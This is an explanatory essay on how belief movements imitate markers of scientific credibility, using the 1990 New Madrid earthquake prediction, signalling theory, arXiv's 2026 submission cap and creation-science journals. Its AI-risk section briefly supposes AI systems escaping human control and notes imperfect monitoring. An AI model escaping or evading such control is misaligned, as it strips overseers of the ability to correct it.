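# How Belief Movements Imitate the Signs of Scientific Forecasting, and What This Means for Judging AI Risk Claims

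## What credibility markers are and why outsiders depend on them

A credibility marker is a visible feature of a claim or its source that outsiders take as a sign of reliability. Probabilities, mathematical models, academic degrees, lists of signatures, careful wording and public bets can all be markers. Most people cannot check a forecast about earthquakes, epidemics or artificial intelligence (AI), so they rely on markers. A marker is informative only when it has an underlying discipline, a working practice such as scoring past forecasts or publishing tests that the claim could fail. Groups committed to a belief can display the markers without the discipline, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge claims that AI is dangerous or safe.

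Americans could read two earthquake warnings in the second half of 1990. Reduced to what an ordinary reader would notice, they looked much alike:

- There is a 50 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, around December 3, 1990. The figure comes from a model of the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon on the Earth's crust. A scientist with a doctorate and some 60 patents made the calculation, and a geophysicist who directs a university earthquake centre vouches for his record.
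- There is a 67 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region within 30 years. The figure comes from a model of how often faults break. Twelve specialists made the calculation, among them scientists from Stanford, Berkeley, Columbia and the California Institute of Technology.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, issued the Missouri warning. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993) reconstructs the episode for the US Geological Survey (USGS). Browning thought that a peak in the tides could set off a fault that was already close to breaking, but he never put the argument before earthquake researchers. A working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel that advises the USGS, eventually repeated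 his calculation. The December 1990 peak was 1.006 times as strong as one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had struck on either date.

The same council had organised the group behind the California warning. *Probabilities of Large Earthquakes in the San Francisco Bay Region, California* (1990) describes the group's method. Its members divided the faults into segments and used historical records, the fault's slip speed and the distance it moved last time to estimate how long each segment takes to build up to a large earthquake. The probability rises with the time since the last large event. They graded the reliability of each estimate from A to E, and four of the six segments got only a C or a D. They also explained that roughly half of the increase from their 1988 figure of about 50 percent came from adding a newly studied fault,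 and most of the rest from higher estimates of slip speed.

Other scientists could challenge work in this form. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, disputed a forecast that gave 95 percent odds of an earthquake at Parkfield, California, before 1993 (it came in 2004). He thought the forecast relied on an ad hoc explanation of one earlier earthquake that did not fit, and that about 60 percent was more defensible.

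The earthquake predicted for Missouri in December 1990 did not happen. The California group had given one chance in three that no earthquake of magnitude 7 would strike the Bay region in the 30 years to 2020, and none did. The results alone gave little reason to prefer one warning to the other. The better reason to prefer the California warning was that specialists had reviewed, disputed and revised the work behind its figure. They have kept revising it, and *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more before 2043.

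### The novice/expert problem

Outsiders face what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise in a field can decide which of two rival experts to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) finds an early version in Plato, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman wanted to show that a layperson's trust in an expert need not always be blind, contrary to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had held that it must be.

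Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. On this definition, a person can have a reputation for expertise without having the expertise. Only experts can judge the truth of most statements that would settle a dispute, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice therefore has to assess the experts instead of the subject, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use this evidence without the expertise they lack, though he agrees that it is the right evidence to look for.

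The first marker is performance in argument. A listener who cannot follow the substance may still notice that one speaker answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman calls this a delicate guide, because a practised debater can sound well informed. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, thinks even this overstates its value. He points out that a believer in a flat Earth can prepare replies to the handful of standard arguments for a round one, while the scientist cannot prepare for an unlimited supply of bad arguments. Browning and his main supporter, the geophysicist David Stewart, were both good lecturers.

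The second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and here Goldman uses some probability theory. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. This is evidence for H to the extent that X is more likely to believe H if it is true than if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the strength of that evidence by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes it and H is false)

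If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for a disciple who follows X 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y has some chance of catching X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for holes in X's reasons. Goldman thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do, so he concludes that outnumbering those scientists would not make creationists more credible than them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold each view is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle about dependent opinions holds in general. A simple count would have worked well in Missouri, because nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction.

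Third, a novice can ask how other qualified people rate the expert. Goldman counts degrees and professional posts as ratings of this kind, since a university that grants a doctorate is certifying that the holder has mastered the methods its own staff think fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the people who grant it, and it covers only their subject. Browning's doctorate was evidence of his knowledge of zoology. Stewart's was in geophysics, which made him far more persuasive. But in the mid-1970s he had promoted a psychic's prediction of a great earthquake in North Carolina, and fourteen of his colleagues had signed a statement that there was no good reason to take it seriously. The public did not learn of this until October 1990, when two newspapers reported it about six weeks before the date Browning had predicted.

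Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot. Researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and their colleagues, who need the same funds, are poorly placed to correct them.

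Goldman thinks the last of the five, the expert's track record, may be the best. His example is a prediction about whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a given day in 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. However, the method works only once the outcomes are known. Harris notes that weather forecasters can prove themselves quickly, while many of climate scientists' predictions take decades to test.

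It also needs an honest record. Browning claimed to have predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake, which hit the San Francisco area in October 1989, and Stewart told reporters that nobody could ignore a batting record like his. A tape of the talk later showed that Browning had told his audience to expect several earthquakes above magnitude 6 around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, at about that date. About 110 earthquakes of that size happen every year, or roughly two a week. For comparison, *The Loma Prieta, California, Earthquake of October 17, 1989*, a USGS paper, reviews more than 20 scientific forecasts for the area, all made before the earthquake.

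Few people in Missouri could have done this checking themselves, and for months nobody did it for them. State emergency officials asked the council to evaluate the prediction in May 1990. The council at first declined because it saw no scientific merit in the prediction, and it didn't release a full evaluation until mid-October. By then, many people were taking the prediction seriously. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on extra earthquake insurance, and many schools in the region closed on December 3. Spence and colleagues think the precautions made the prediction more believable, since people assumed that officials who handed out survival guides must have had a reason.

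### Markers and the disciplines behind them

Harris observes that a person's "trappings of expertise", such as reputation, credentials and positions, may not match their actual expertise. How often this happens depends on how honestly institutions award these trappings and on who makes the effort to pursue them. The other markers people use to judge forecasts can be unreliable in the same way.

| Marker | What an outsider tends to infer | Underlying discipline |
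|---|---|---|
| Probability | The forecaster has measured the uncertainty | Scoring many past forecasts to see whether events given 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time |
| Model | The conclusion follows from data | Publishing the assumptions, testing them on new data and revising the model when it fails |
| Credential | The person knows this subject | Training and examination in the subject at hand, by people who can fail the candidate |
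| Signature list | Many experts reached the same view | Signatories with relevant knowledge who each examined the claim for themselves |
| Conditional wording | The forecaster is careful about what is known | Stating the condition precisely, along with what would count as an error if it is met |
| Bet | The person believes the claim enough to risk a loss | Terms that both sides accept in advance, a date, a way to settle disputes and a stake that hurts to lose |

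Outsiders usually see only the first column. Checking the third takes time and sometimes requires unpublished documents. Even a genuine marker doesn't guarantee that its owner is still doing the work. In *Pseudoexpertise*, Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues (2021) define a pseudoexpert as someone who seeks the status of an expert but is unable or unwilling to do the expert's job, which includes telling laypeople what the field as a whole has found. Because the definition includes people who are unwilling, it can apply to those with real qualifications. One case they discuss is Peter Duesberg, a working scientist who used his standing to promote a denialist view of AIDS.

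The discipline makes errors easier to find and should make them rarer over many forecasts, though it does not guarantee a correct answer either, as Parkfield showed.

### Belief movements and AI risk

Here, a belief movement is an organised group that shares a contested belief and works to spread it, whether or not the belief is true. Sociology has a similarly neutral idea. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) study groups that pursue a research programme or a way of thinking against resistance from their colleagues, and they regard such groups as one of the main ways in which knowledge changes. They expect a movement to do well when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing view, when it can get jobs and money, when it has laboratories or conferences in which to recruit, and when its members present their ideas in terms that appeal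 to the field. They do not list being right as a condition. The blog essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) mentions the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted wisdom did not fit their own experience. Their grievance and shared cause were no reason to think them mistaken.

People who warn of AI catastrophe think that systems more capable than humans could escape human control or help someone cause mass harm, and that the result might be as bad as human extinction. Some think this is likely if companies keep building AI with present methods, while others think only that the chance is too high to ignore. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, non-profit groups such as the Center for AI Safety,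 and the heads of some of the companies that build the systems. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, rejects the warnings, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually as earlier technologies did, and technology investors such as Marc Andreessen, who has money in the industry. As of late 2026, leading AI systems often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The methods for controlling and monitoring them are still imperfect.

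Both camps include organised groups that raise money and lobby governments, so the term "belief movement" applies to both. Either camp may also slip into science mimicry, which means adopting the appearance of science without its methods of testing and correction. An outsider who catches a group doing this has learned that its markers deserve little weight, but would still have to judge its central claim on whatever other evidence there is.

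A true and frightening claim can attract imitators because people are already largely persuaded of it. The danger at New Madrid, for example, was real. Three earthquakes of about magnitude 8 struck the area in the winter of 1811–12, and one of them levelled the town. In 1990 seismologists put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more at about 50 percent within 15 to 30 years, although the chance of a magnitude 7 in any particular two days was only about 1 in 60,000. Years of research and local arguments over building codes had made residents aware of the risk, which is partly why Browning found a ready audience. After the prediction failed, Spence and colleagues worried that people in the region would stop preparing for the earthquakes they do face.

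## How imitation weakens a marker

David Stewart's doctorate in geophysics helped persuade people in Missouri because geophysicists seldom vouch for baseless predictions. If many did, his degree would have been weaker evidence, even with the same training. A marker's value to an outsider therefore depends on how many unreliable sources also display it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

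odds that a source is reliable after seeing the marker = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

A marker's likelihood ratio is the share of reliable sources that display it divided by the share of unreliable sources that do. Goldman's ratio for a second expert's agreement has the same form.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 sources are reliable, and that 80 percent of reliable sources but only 10 percent of unreliable ones attach a numerical probability to their forecasts. Reliable sources are then 8 times as likely to state a probability, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Of the 24 sources that state one, 16 are reliable and 8 are unreliable, so a source that states a probability has a 67 percent chance of being reliable.

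If the unreliable sources then learn that numbers impress people, and 70 percent of them start stating probabilities, the likelihood ratio falls to 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. Now 56 unreliable sources state probabilities, along with the same 16 reliable ones. An outsider who sees a probability should therefore put the chance that its source is reliable at 22 percent, barely more than the 20 percent they started with. This happens even though the reliable sources haven't changed how they work.

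| Unreliable sources with the marker | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a source with the marker is reliable | Chance that a source without it is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 22% | 14% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 17% | 50% |

Reliable sources cannot give up a copied marker without looking less reliable, as long as imitators use it less often than they do (see the last column). The marker counts against a source only when imitators use it more often than reliable sources do.

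Outsiders seldom know these percentages, so they rely on habits that may be years out of date. Someone who learned to trust numbers when the ratio was 8 may still give 67 percent credence to sources that now deserve 22 percent.

Several markers aren't necessarily better evidence than one. If two markers were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 8, their combined ratio would be 64, enough to raise the probability from 20 to 94 percent. But a group that copies the charts of a scientific report will probably copy its footnotes too. For an outsider who has already seen the charts, the footnotes add little evidence, much as the disciple's agreement added none in Goldman's example.

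A marker can also become less useful if there are more unreliable sources, even if the same share of them copy it. If there were 160 unreliable sources instead of 80, and 10 percent of them still stated probabilities, 16 would do so, the same number as among the reliable sources. The likelihood ratio would still be 8, but the starting odds would fall to 1 to 8, so an outsider who sees a stated probability should be only 50 percent confident that the source is reliable.

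### What keeps a signal honest

If a marker brings rewards, unreliable sources have a reason to copy it until the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this doesn't happen. He considered an employer who can see applicants' education but cannot tell how productive they are until some time after hiring them.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive. It does come more easily to the productive workers, who pay y/2 in money, time and effort for y units of it, while the others pay y. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement is worth a raise of 1. Two conditions follow:

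- The less productive workers do not bother if the education costs them more than the raise, which means y* > 1.
- The more productive workers get the education if it costs them less than the raise, which means y*/2 < 1, or y* < 2.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, for instance, meeting the requirement costs a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive worker 1.5, so a raise of 1 is worth it only for the more productive worker. The employer expects educated workers to be more productive and is right, so nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

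Spence also found equilibria in which the education requirement doesn't separate the two kinds of worker. Suppose that half the workers are of each kind, and that the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Even the less productive workers now gain by meeting the requirement, because the education costs them 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. Everyone gets the education, so the employer learns nothing from it, but any worker who skipped it would be worse off. In a pooling equilibrium like this one, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

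In the same model, suppose faking becomes easier because a new technique halves the cost of education for everyone. The old requirement of 1.5 stops working, because less productive workers can now meet it at a cost of 0.75. The employer can separate the two groups again by raising the requirement to between 2 and 4. But if the technique halves the cost only for less productive workers, both groups face the same cost, y/2, and no requirement can separate them.

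Spence's employer sees how workers perform after each round of hiring and revises any mistaken belief about education. Someone who judges forecasts about the year 2100 gets no such correction, so a mistaken belief about a marker can last much longer.

In biology, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that a signal must be wasteful to be honest. On this view, a peacock's train proves his quality because a weaker bird could not bear the burden. Researchers have since applied the idea to blood donation, trophy hunting and religious ritual. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that the principle is mistaken. They derived a general solution for games in which the receiver cannot see the signaller's quality and the signaller would gain by exaggerating it. In an honest equilibrium, sending the signal may harm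 the signallers, have no net effect on them or even benefit them. Honesty depends on the trade-off facing a cheat, who must stand to lose more than he gains from a false signal. In the paper's discussion, they add that the peacock's train does not hinder his movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made half the signallers high quality and half low quality. Each signaller sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. All the signallers wanted the prize, but receivers did well only if they gave it to high-quality signallers and refused it to the others.

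The experimenters varied two things separately. One was whether high-quality signallers paid to send the stronger symbol, sent it for free or earned a little by sending it. This had no significant effect, and 57 to 60 percent of signals were honest in each case. The other was how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one. When it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more, which is more than the prize, and high-quality signallers only 200 more, 71 percent of signals were honest. Honesty fell to 56 percent when it cost everyone 1,500 more, and to 49 percent when both symbols cost the same. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by guessing.

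Számadó, Samu and Takács give the example of a child who tells their parents about a good grade. Sharing the news takes no effort, and the child enjoys it, but the parents can usually believe it. Presumably a child who lied would expect the school to expose the lie eventually.

A costly signal, in the sense that matters for judging forecasts, is one that harms the sender more, or benefits them less, when they send it falsely. A public forecast with a date can be a costly signal even though publishing it takes almost no money or effort, because a bad forecaster may lose their reputation when someone later checks it, while a good one has little to fear. This works only if somebody checks, and for months nobody checked Browning's claims.

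### Sincerity and accuracy

Spence noted that a signal may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but unrelated to another ability, so an employer can use it to fill some jobs and not others. An outsider judging a forecaster faces a similar difficulty, because many of the most impressive signals distinguish sincere people from insincere ones without showing who is right.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term credibility-enhancing displays for acts that people would have strong reason to avoid if they did not hold the beliefs they profess. If a stranger says that a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it, onlookers have good reason to think the stranger believes it, but they will not know whether it is safe until the next day. Fasting, celibacy and martyrdom are religious examples. A fraud would be reluctant to imitate them, but followers of incompatible faiths have all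 made such sacrifices, so the sacrifices cannot show which faith is true.

Sincerity is still some evidence of accuracy, because frauds are one kind of unreliable source. In the example of 20 reliable and 80 unreliable sources, suppose that all the reliable ones are sincere and half of the unreliable ones are frauds. If every sincere source makes a sacrifice and no fraud does, 20 reliable and 40 unreliable sources make one. An outsider who sees a source make the sacrifice should then raise their confidence that it is reliable from 20 percent to 33 percent. A larger sacrifice could not raise it further, because there are no frauds left to exclude. If all 80 unreliable sources had been sincere, they would have made the sacrifice too, and the figure would have stayed at 20 percent.

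Most members of a belief movement probably believe what they say. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn of catastrophe has shown conviction, as has an investor who puts most of a fortune into AI expecting the technology to be safe. But people who held these beliefs mistakenly would have done the same. An outsider learns more from arrangements that penalise error as well as insincerity, such as a bet on whether an event will happen by a given date.

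### Mimicry without a deceiver

Sincere people can also imitate science without meaning to. Blancke, Boudry and Pigliucci (2017), in *Why Do Irrational Beliefs Mimic Science?*, explain this with an approach they borrow from epidemiology, which asks why some beliefs spread from person to person more easily than others. They identify four factors that help a belief in scientific dress:

- It gets past the checks that people apply to new information.
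- Few people understand what gives science its authority.
- The word "science" works as an argument in its own right.
- Most people will not make the effort to look more closely.

Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman (2018), in *Whence pseudoscience?*, argue that people check whether a claim fits what they already believe and whether its source seems competent and honest. But these habits evolved for conversations between individuals, and they work badly on technical material that has passed through a long chain of experts. People therefore fall back on features such as technical language, sophisticated equipment, statistics and credentials, which often do indicate real science. A version of a belief that has these features convinces more people than a plain version, and those people pass it on in that form.

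This imitation does not have to be deliberate. Blancke and his co-authors compare it to a frog's bright colours, which scare off predators even though the frog is unaware of them. They think some promoters of pseudoscience are conscious frauds, but most may be true believers. A believer might add a graph to a leaflet because serious publications have graphs.

Real science also develops by a kind of selection. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, point out that scientists have biases and favourite theories like everyone else, and rarely refute their own ideas, but their colleagues readily do. Scientific institutions reward this, so ideas that conflict with the evidence tend to disappear even when their inventors cling to them. Phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, was once taught at major European universities and eventually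 collapsed in this way. Outside such institutions, a belief that conflicts with the evidence can still spread if it is appealing and looks respectable. Its products may superficially resemble those of science, as the journals of creation science do.

The examples in this account are beliefs that scientists had already rejected, such as creationism, homeopathy and astrology. A true belief could acquire the outward signs of science in the same way, if its supporters found that graphs and technical words persuaded people.

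In *The illusion of credibility*, Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues tested part of the theory with pairs of posts from the social network X about climate change, evolution and health care. One post in each pair agreed with the scientific consensus and the other was pseudoscientific. In a preparatory survey of 108 Americans, respondents often said that graphics, statistics and the names of organisations had guided their judgements. The more scientific they thought a post was, the more credible they tended to find it (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

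For the main experiment, the researchers edited the pseudoscientific posts to add or remove such features. For example, they added a statistical graph to a post about homeopathy and replaced the graph in a post denying climate change with a generic picture of the weather. They then showed 660 people three pairs of posts and asked them to choose the more appealing post in each pair and rate how scientific both posts seemed.

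The editing clearly affected the ratings (F(2,657) = 46.22). This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and would be close to 1 if the editing had made no difference. The effect was most consistent for climate change, where adding features raised the ratings and removing features lowered them. For health care, only the posts with added features and the posts with features removed differed significantly from each other.

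The evidence about people's choices is much weaker. The researchers preregistered a test of whether the editing changed how many times each person chose a pseudoscientific post, from zero to three, and found no significant effect. They found one only after they sorted people into those who never chose such a post and those who did so at least once, and even then only between posts with added features and posts with features removed. Trying a second analysis after the first has failed makes a chance finding more likely, so this result is no more than a hint that scientific features attract an audience.

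The paper also states that 39 percent of all clicks, or 186, were mistaken, meaning that someone chose the pseudoscientific post and rated it as the more scientific of the two. This cannot be right as written, because 660 people making three choices each would make 1,980 choices, and 186 is about 9 percent of that. The authors probably divided by the number of times people chose a pseudoscientific post, which would have been about 480. If so, most of the people who preferred a pseudoscientific post did not think it was more scientific than the other post.

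Some psychologists doubt that people adopt pseudoscience because they mistake it for science. They think it attracts people by offering satisfying explanations, with impressive labels and apparent mechanisms, and that people keep believing it because their group does. They cite experiments in which scientific language made a source seem more credible but did not change what readers believed. They add that people who distrust science are more likely to believe in pseudoscience, which would be surprising if respect for science were what misled them.

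Both explanations may be partly right. Blancke and colleagues themselves think that pseudoscience owes much of its success to its intuitive appeal, and that people like a scientific label partly because it helps them justify their beliefs to others. If the objection is correct, teaching people to recognise imitation markers would do little to change the minds of committed believers, but it would still help people who have not taken a side. They have to decide how much weight to give a graph or a doctorate, and that depends on which sources display them, whatever persuaded the believers.

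### When imitation becomes cheaper

How hard a marker is to imitate can change quickly. Until recently, a long technical paper with equations and references was at least a sign of weeks or months of work. Many researchers, including those who study AI, post such papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before any journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators look for low-quality work, but they do not review each paper as a journal would.

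Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv would respond by limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time from 1 October 2026. According to Boboris, before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well above it. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

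Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers, and many more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. Checking these can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

An outsider can't tell from the totals how much less to trust a technical paper now, because the totals include good papers as well as bad ones, and AI also speeds up real research. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap for this reason. A scientist whose AI tools run analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and Avasthi complains that how much of this work enters the record will depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Under the cap, someone with ten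 sound results would need five months to post them all.

In Spence's terms, AI has made papers easier to produce for careful and careless authors alike, so arXiv needs a requirement that careless authors would find harder to meet. The cap only partly meets that need. An author with two good papers and eight thin ones now has a reason to hold back the thin ones, because each would use up a place. But an author who has only thin papers can still submit two a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having their members take turns submitting, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

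The archive had already tried other measures. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed. Since January 2026 it has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. Gault adds that in May it said it would ban people for a year if they submitted AI slop. A ban is closer to the trade-off that Számadó and his colleagues describe, because it penalises only careless authors. But moderators, who are already short of time, have to identify the bad papers before they can ban anyone.

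## Journals, institutes and degrees in creation science and intelligent design

Creation science is an attempt to find scientific evidence for the account of origins in the Book of Genesis. Its supporters hold that God made the Earth and the basic kinds of living things between 6,000 and 20,000 years ago, and that a worldwide flood later shaped the rocks. Geologists put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. Intelligent design, which emerged in the late 1980s, is the claim that some features of living things must be the work of a designer. It leaves out the dates and the flood.

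American opponents of evolution had earlier relied on bans such as the one in Arkansas, which prohibited the teaching of evolution in public schools from the 1920s until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1968. By then some opponents had changed their approach. Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed*, links the change to new biology textbooks that made evolution a major theme, and to *The Genesis Flood* (1961), by John Whitcomb and Henry Morris. Over the next four decades the movement acquired a learned society, a research institute, a graduate school and several journals. It also briefly had a paper in a mainstream journal.

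### A society and a graduate school

The Creation Research Society broke away from the American Scientific Affiliation in 1963. Its voting members need at least a master's degree in a scientific field, according to *Creationist finances* (Lippard, 2007). The society has published a peer-reviewed quarterly since 1964. One article in it, *A Suggested Mnemonic Device for Creationism* (Curtis, 2026), offers a picture of a cross anchored in rocks to help readers remember an argument against evolution.

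The Creation Research Society asks for qualifications, as many learned societies do, but it also requires every member, voting or not, to accept a statement of belief. Members affirm that the Bible's assertions are historically and scientifically true, that Noah's flood was "worldwide in its extent and effect", and that living things have changed only within their original created kinds (Creation Research Society, 2021). A geological society, by contrast, admits people who know geology and does not require them to hold a particular view about floods.

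Edward Boudreaux, the main scientific witness for a creationist law in Louisiana, told legislators that there were about a thousand recognised creation scientists with master's degrees or doctorates, all of them members of this society or the Institute for Creation Research. Their degrees may well have been genuine, but their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Like the disciple in Goldman's example, a member of the society professes belief in the flood whether or not it happened, because people who doubt it cannot join. An outsider could learn something from the number of qualified people who chose to join, but only by comparing it with the number who did not.

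The Institute for Creation Research began in 1970 as part of a Christian college in San Diego that Morris had helped to set up. When the institute became independent in 1981, it adopted a statement of faith. Staff and trustees must sign the statement every year, and the by-laws forbid changing it. The statement has two versions. The "tenets of Biblical creationism" refer to a deluge in the days of Noah, and the "tenets of scientific creationism" to a "global hydraulic cataclysm". The institute wanted tax-supported schools to teach the scientific version alongside evolution, and Christian schools to teach both versions.

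Its graduate school described its courses as "similar in factual content" to those of other graduate colleges, but its teachers were committed to both sets of tenets. Outsiders can learn something from a science degree because examiners can fail a student who reasons badly and pass one who reasons well to a conclusion they dislike. Teachers who had signed these tenets could still fail students for bad reasoning, but they would have had trouble passing a student who argued well against the tenets, at least on origins. After the school moved to Texas, the state's higher education board refused in 2008 to let it award master's degrees in science education, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2010.

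### Peer review with a fixed conclusion

In peer review, an editor asks other specialists to look for faults in a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Creationists have put real effort into peer review. The International Conference on Creationism (2003) describes its procedure in the preface to that year's proceedings. An author first submits a 500-word summary, which an official judges by at least five criteria. The official scores four of these, on matters such as originality and importance, from 1 to 5, and the summary needs an average of at least 3. The first criterion on the list is whether the author has formulated the topic "within a young-earth, young-universe framework". It gets no score, so it seems to be a condition of entry.

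The full paper then goes to three referees, if the editor can find that many, for double-blind review. They score it on up to twelve criteria. Most of these would suit any journal, such as whether the paper considers alternative explanations, admits its limitations, uses sound methods and interprets its data properly. The twelfth, applied only where relevant, is whether the paper is faithful to a particular way of interpreting Scripture.

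The conference still works much the same way. The International Conference on Creationism's *Author Instruction Manual and Style Guide* (2026) promises blind review by two or three people and tells authors to suggest reviewers who can judge the work critically, even if they might not be favourable. Fewer than half of full-paper proposals lead to an accepted manuscript. Authors must also explain how their work will contribute to the "Creation model of origins". An outsider who checked only for anonymous referees and a high rejection rate would find both. The referees may well catch a faulty calculation of how fast a sediment settled, but the procedure has no obvious place for a sound calculation showing that the sediment is millions of years old.

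The Institute for Creation Research's *International Journal for Creation Research* made some room for critics. Under its rules, reprinted in the *Reason* magazine article *The Sincerest Form of Flattery*, a paper from outside the young-Earth framework could qualify if its criticism was very constructive and it offered a possible young-Earth alternative. The editor was also told not to be afraid to reject a paper that was against the institute's interests, as judged by its tenets.

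*Answers Research Journal*, which the ministry Answers in Genesis launched in 2008, asked contributors the same question about a young-Earth framework. The online magazine Slate mocked it for letting authors suggest their own reviewers, but this is weak evidence against it because many mainstream journals do the same. The journal also allowed pen names. Two contributors, who reportedly had doctorates and worked at prominent research facilities, used them to hide their creationism until they were more senior. They may have had good reason to fear how colleagues would react, but readers cannot check the qualifications of someone using a pen name.

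In a tract on peer review described by the magazine Discover, some creationists raised a further difficulty. If every creationist with formal training in a field wrote a paper together, nobody qualified would be left to review it.

### What the courts found

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law that required public schools to give "balanced treatment" to creation science and evolution. Its author, Paul Ellwanger, was a respiratory therapist with no training in science or law who had circulated a model bill around the country. His letters show that some of the imitation was deliberate. He advised supporters to keep ministers out of public view and not to mix "creation-science" with "creation-religion". He wrote to another correspondent that "we're not making any scientific claims for creation".

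William Overton, the federal judge who heard the challenge to the law, found that no recognised scientific journal had published an article supporting the theory that the law described. Some of the state's witnesses blamed this on closed-minded scientists, but none of them produced a paper that a journal had refused. If journals had been rejecting good work out of prejudice, the witnesses should have had rejected manuscripts to show the court.

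Creationists could publish in scientific journals. Robert Gentry described tiny haloes of radiation damage in granite and fossil wood that seemed hard to reconcile with standard methods of dating rocks. Other scientists discussed the finding as a minor mystery. Overton noted that it had not led to any scientific hypothesis that would explain a young Earth or a worldwide flood.

He was also impressed by Marianne Wilson, who ran the science curriculum in the state's largest school district. Her school board had told her to write a guide to teaching creation science, a subject she had barely heard of. She and a committee of science teachers read nearly all the creationist literature and agreed unanimously that it was religion. The board insisted on a guide anyway. Outside the creationist literature, she could not find one scientific work that supported creation science, and had to use material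 like a *Reader's Digest* article on atomic clocks.

Overton struck down the law in January 1982 because it advanced religion. On the way to that result he decided what science is. The opinion in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* gives it five essential characteristics, largely from the testimony of the philosopher Michael Ruse:

- It is guided by natural law.
- It explains things by reference to natural law.
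- It is testable against the empirical world.
- Its conclusions are tentative.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

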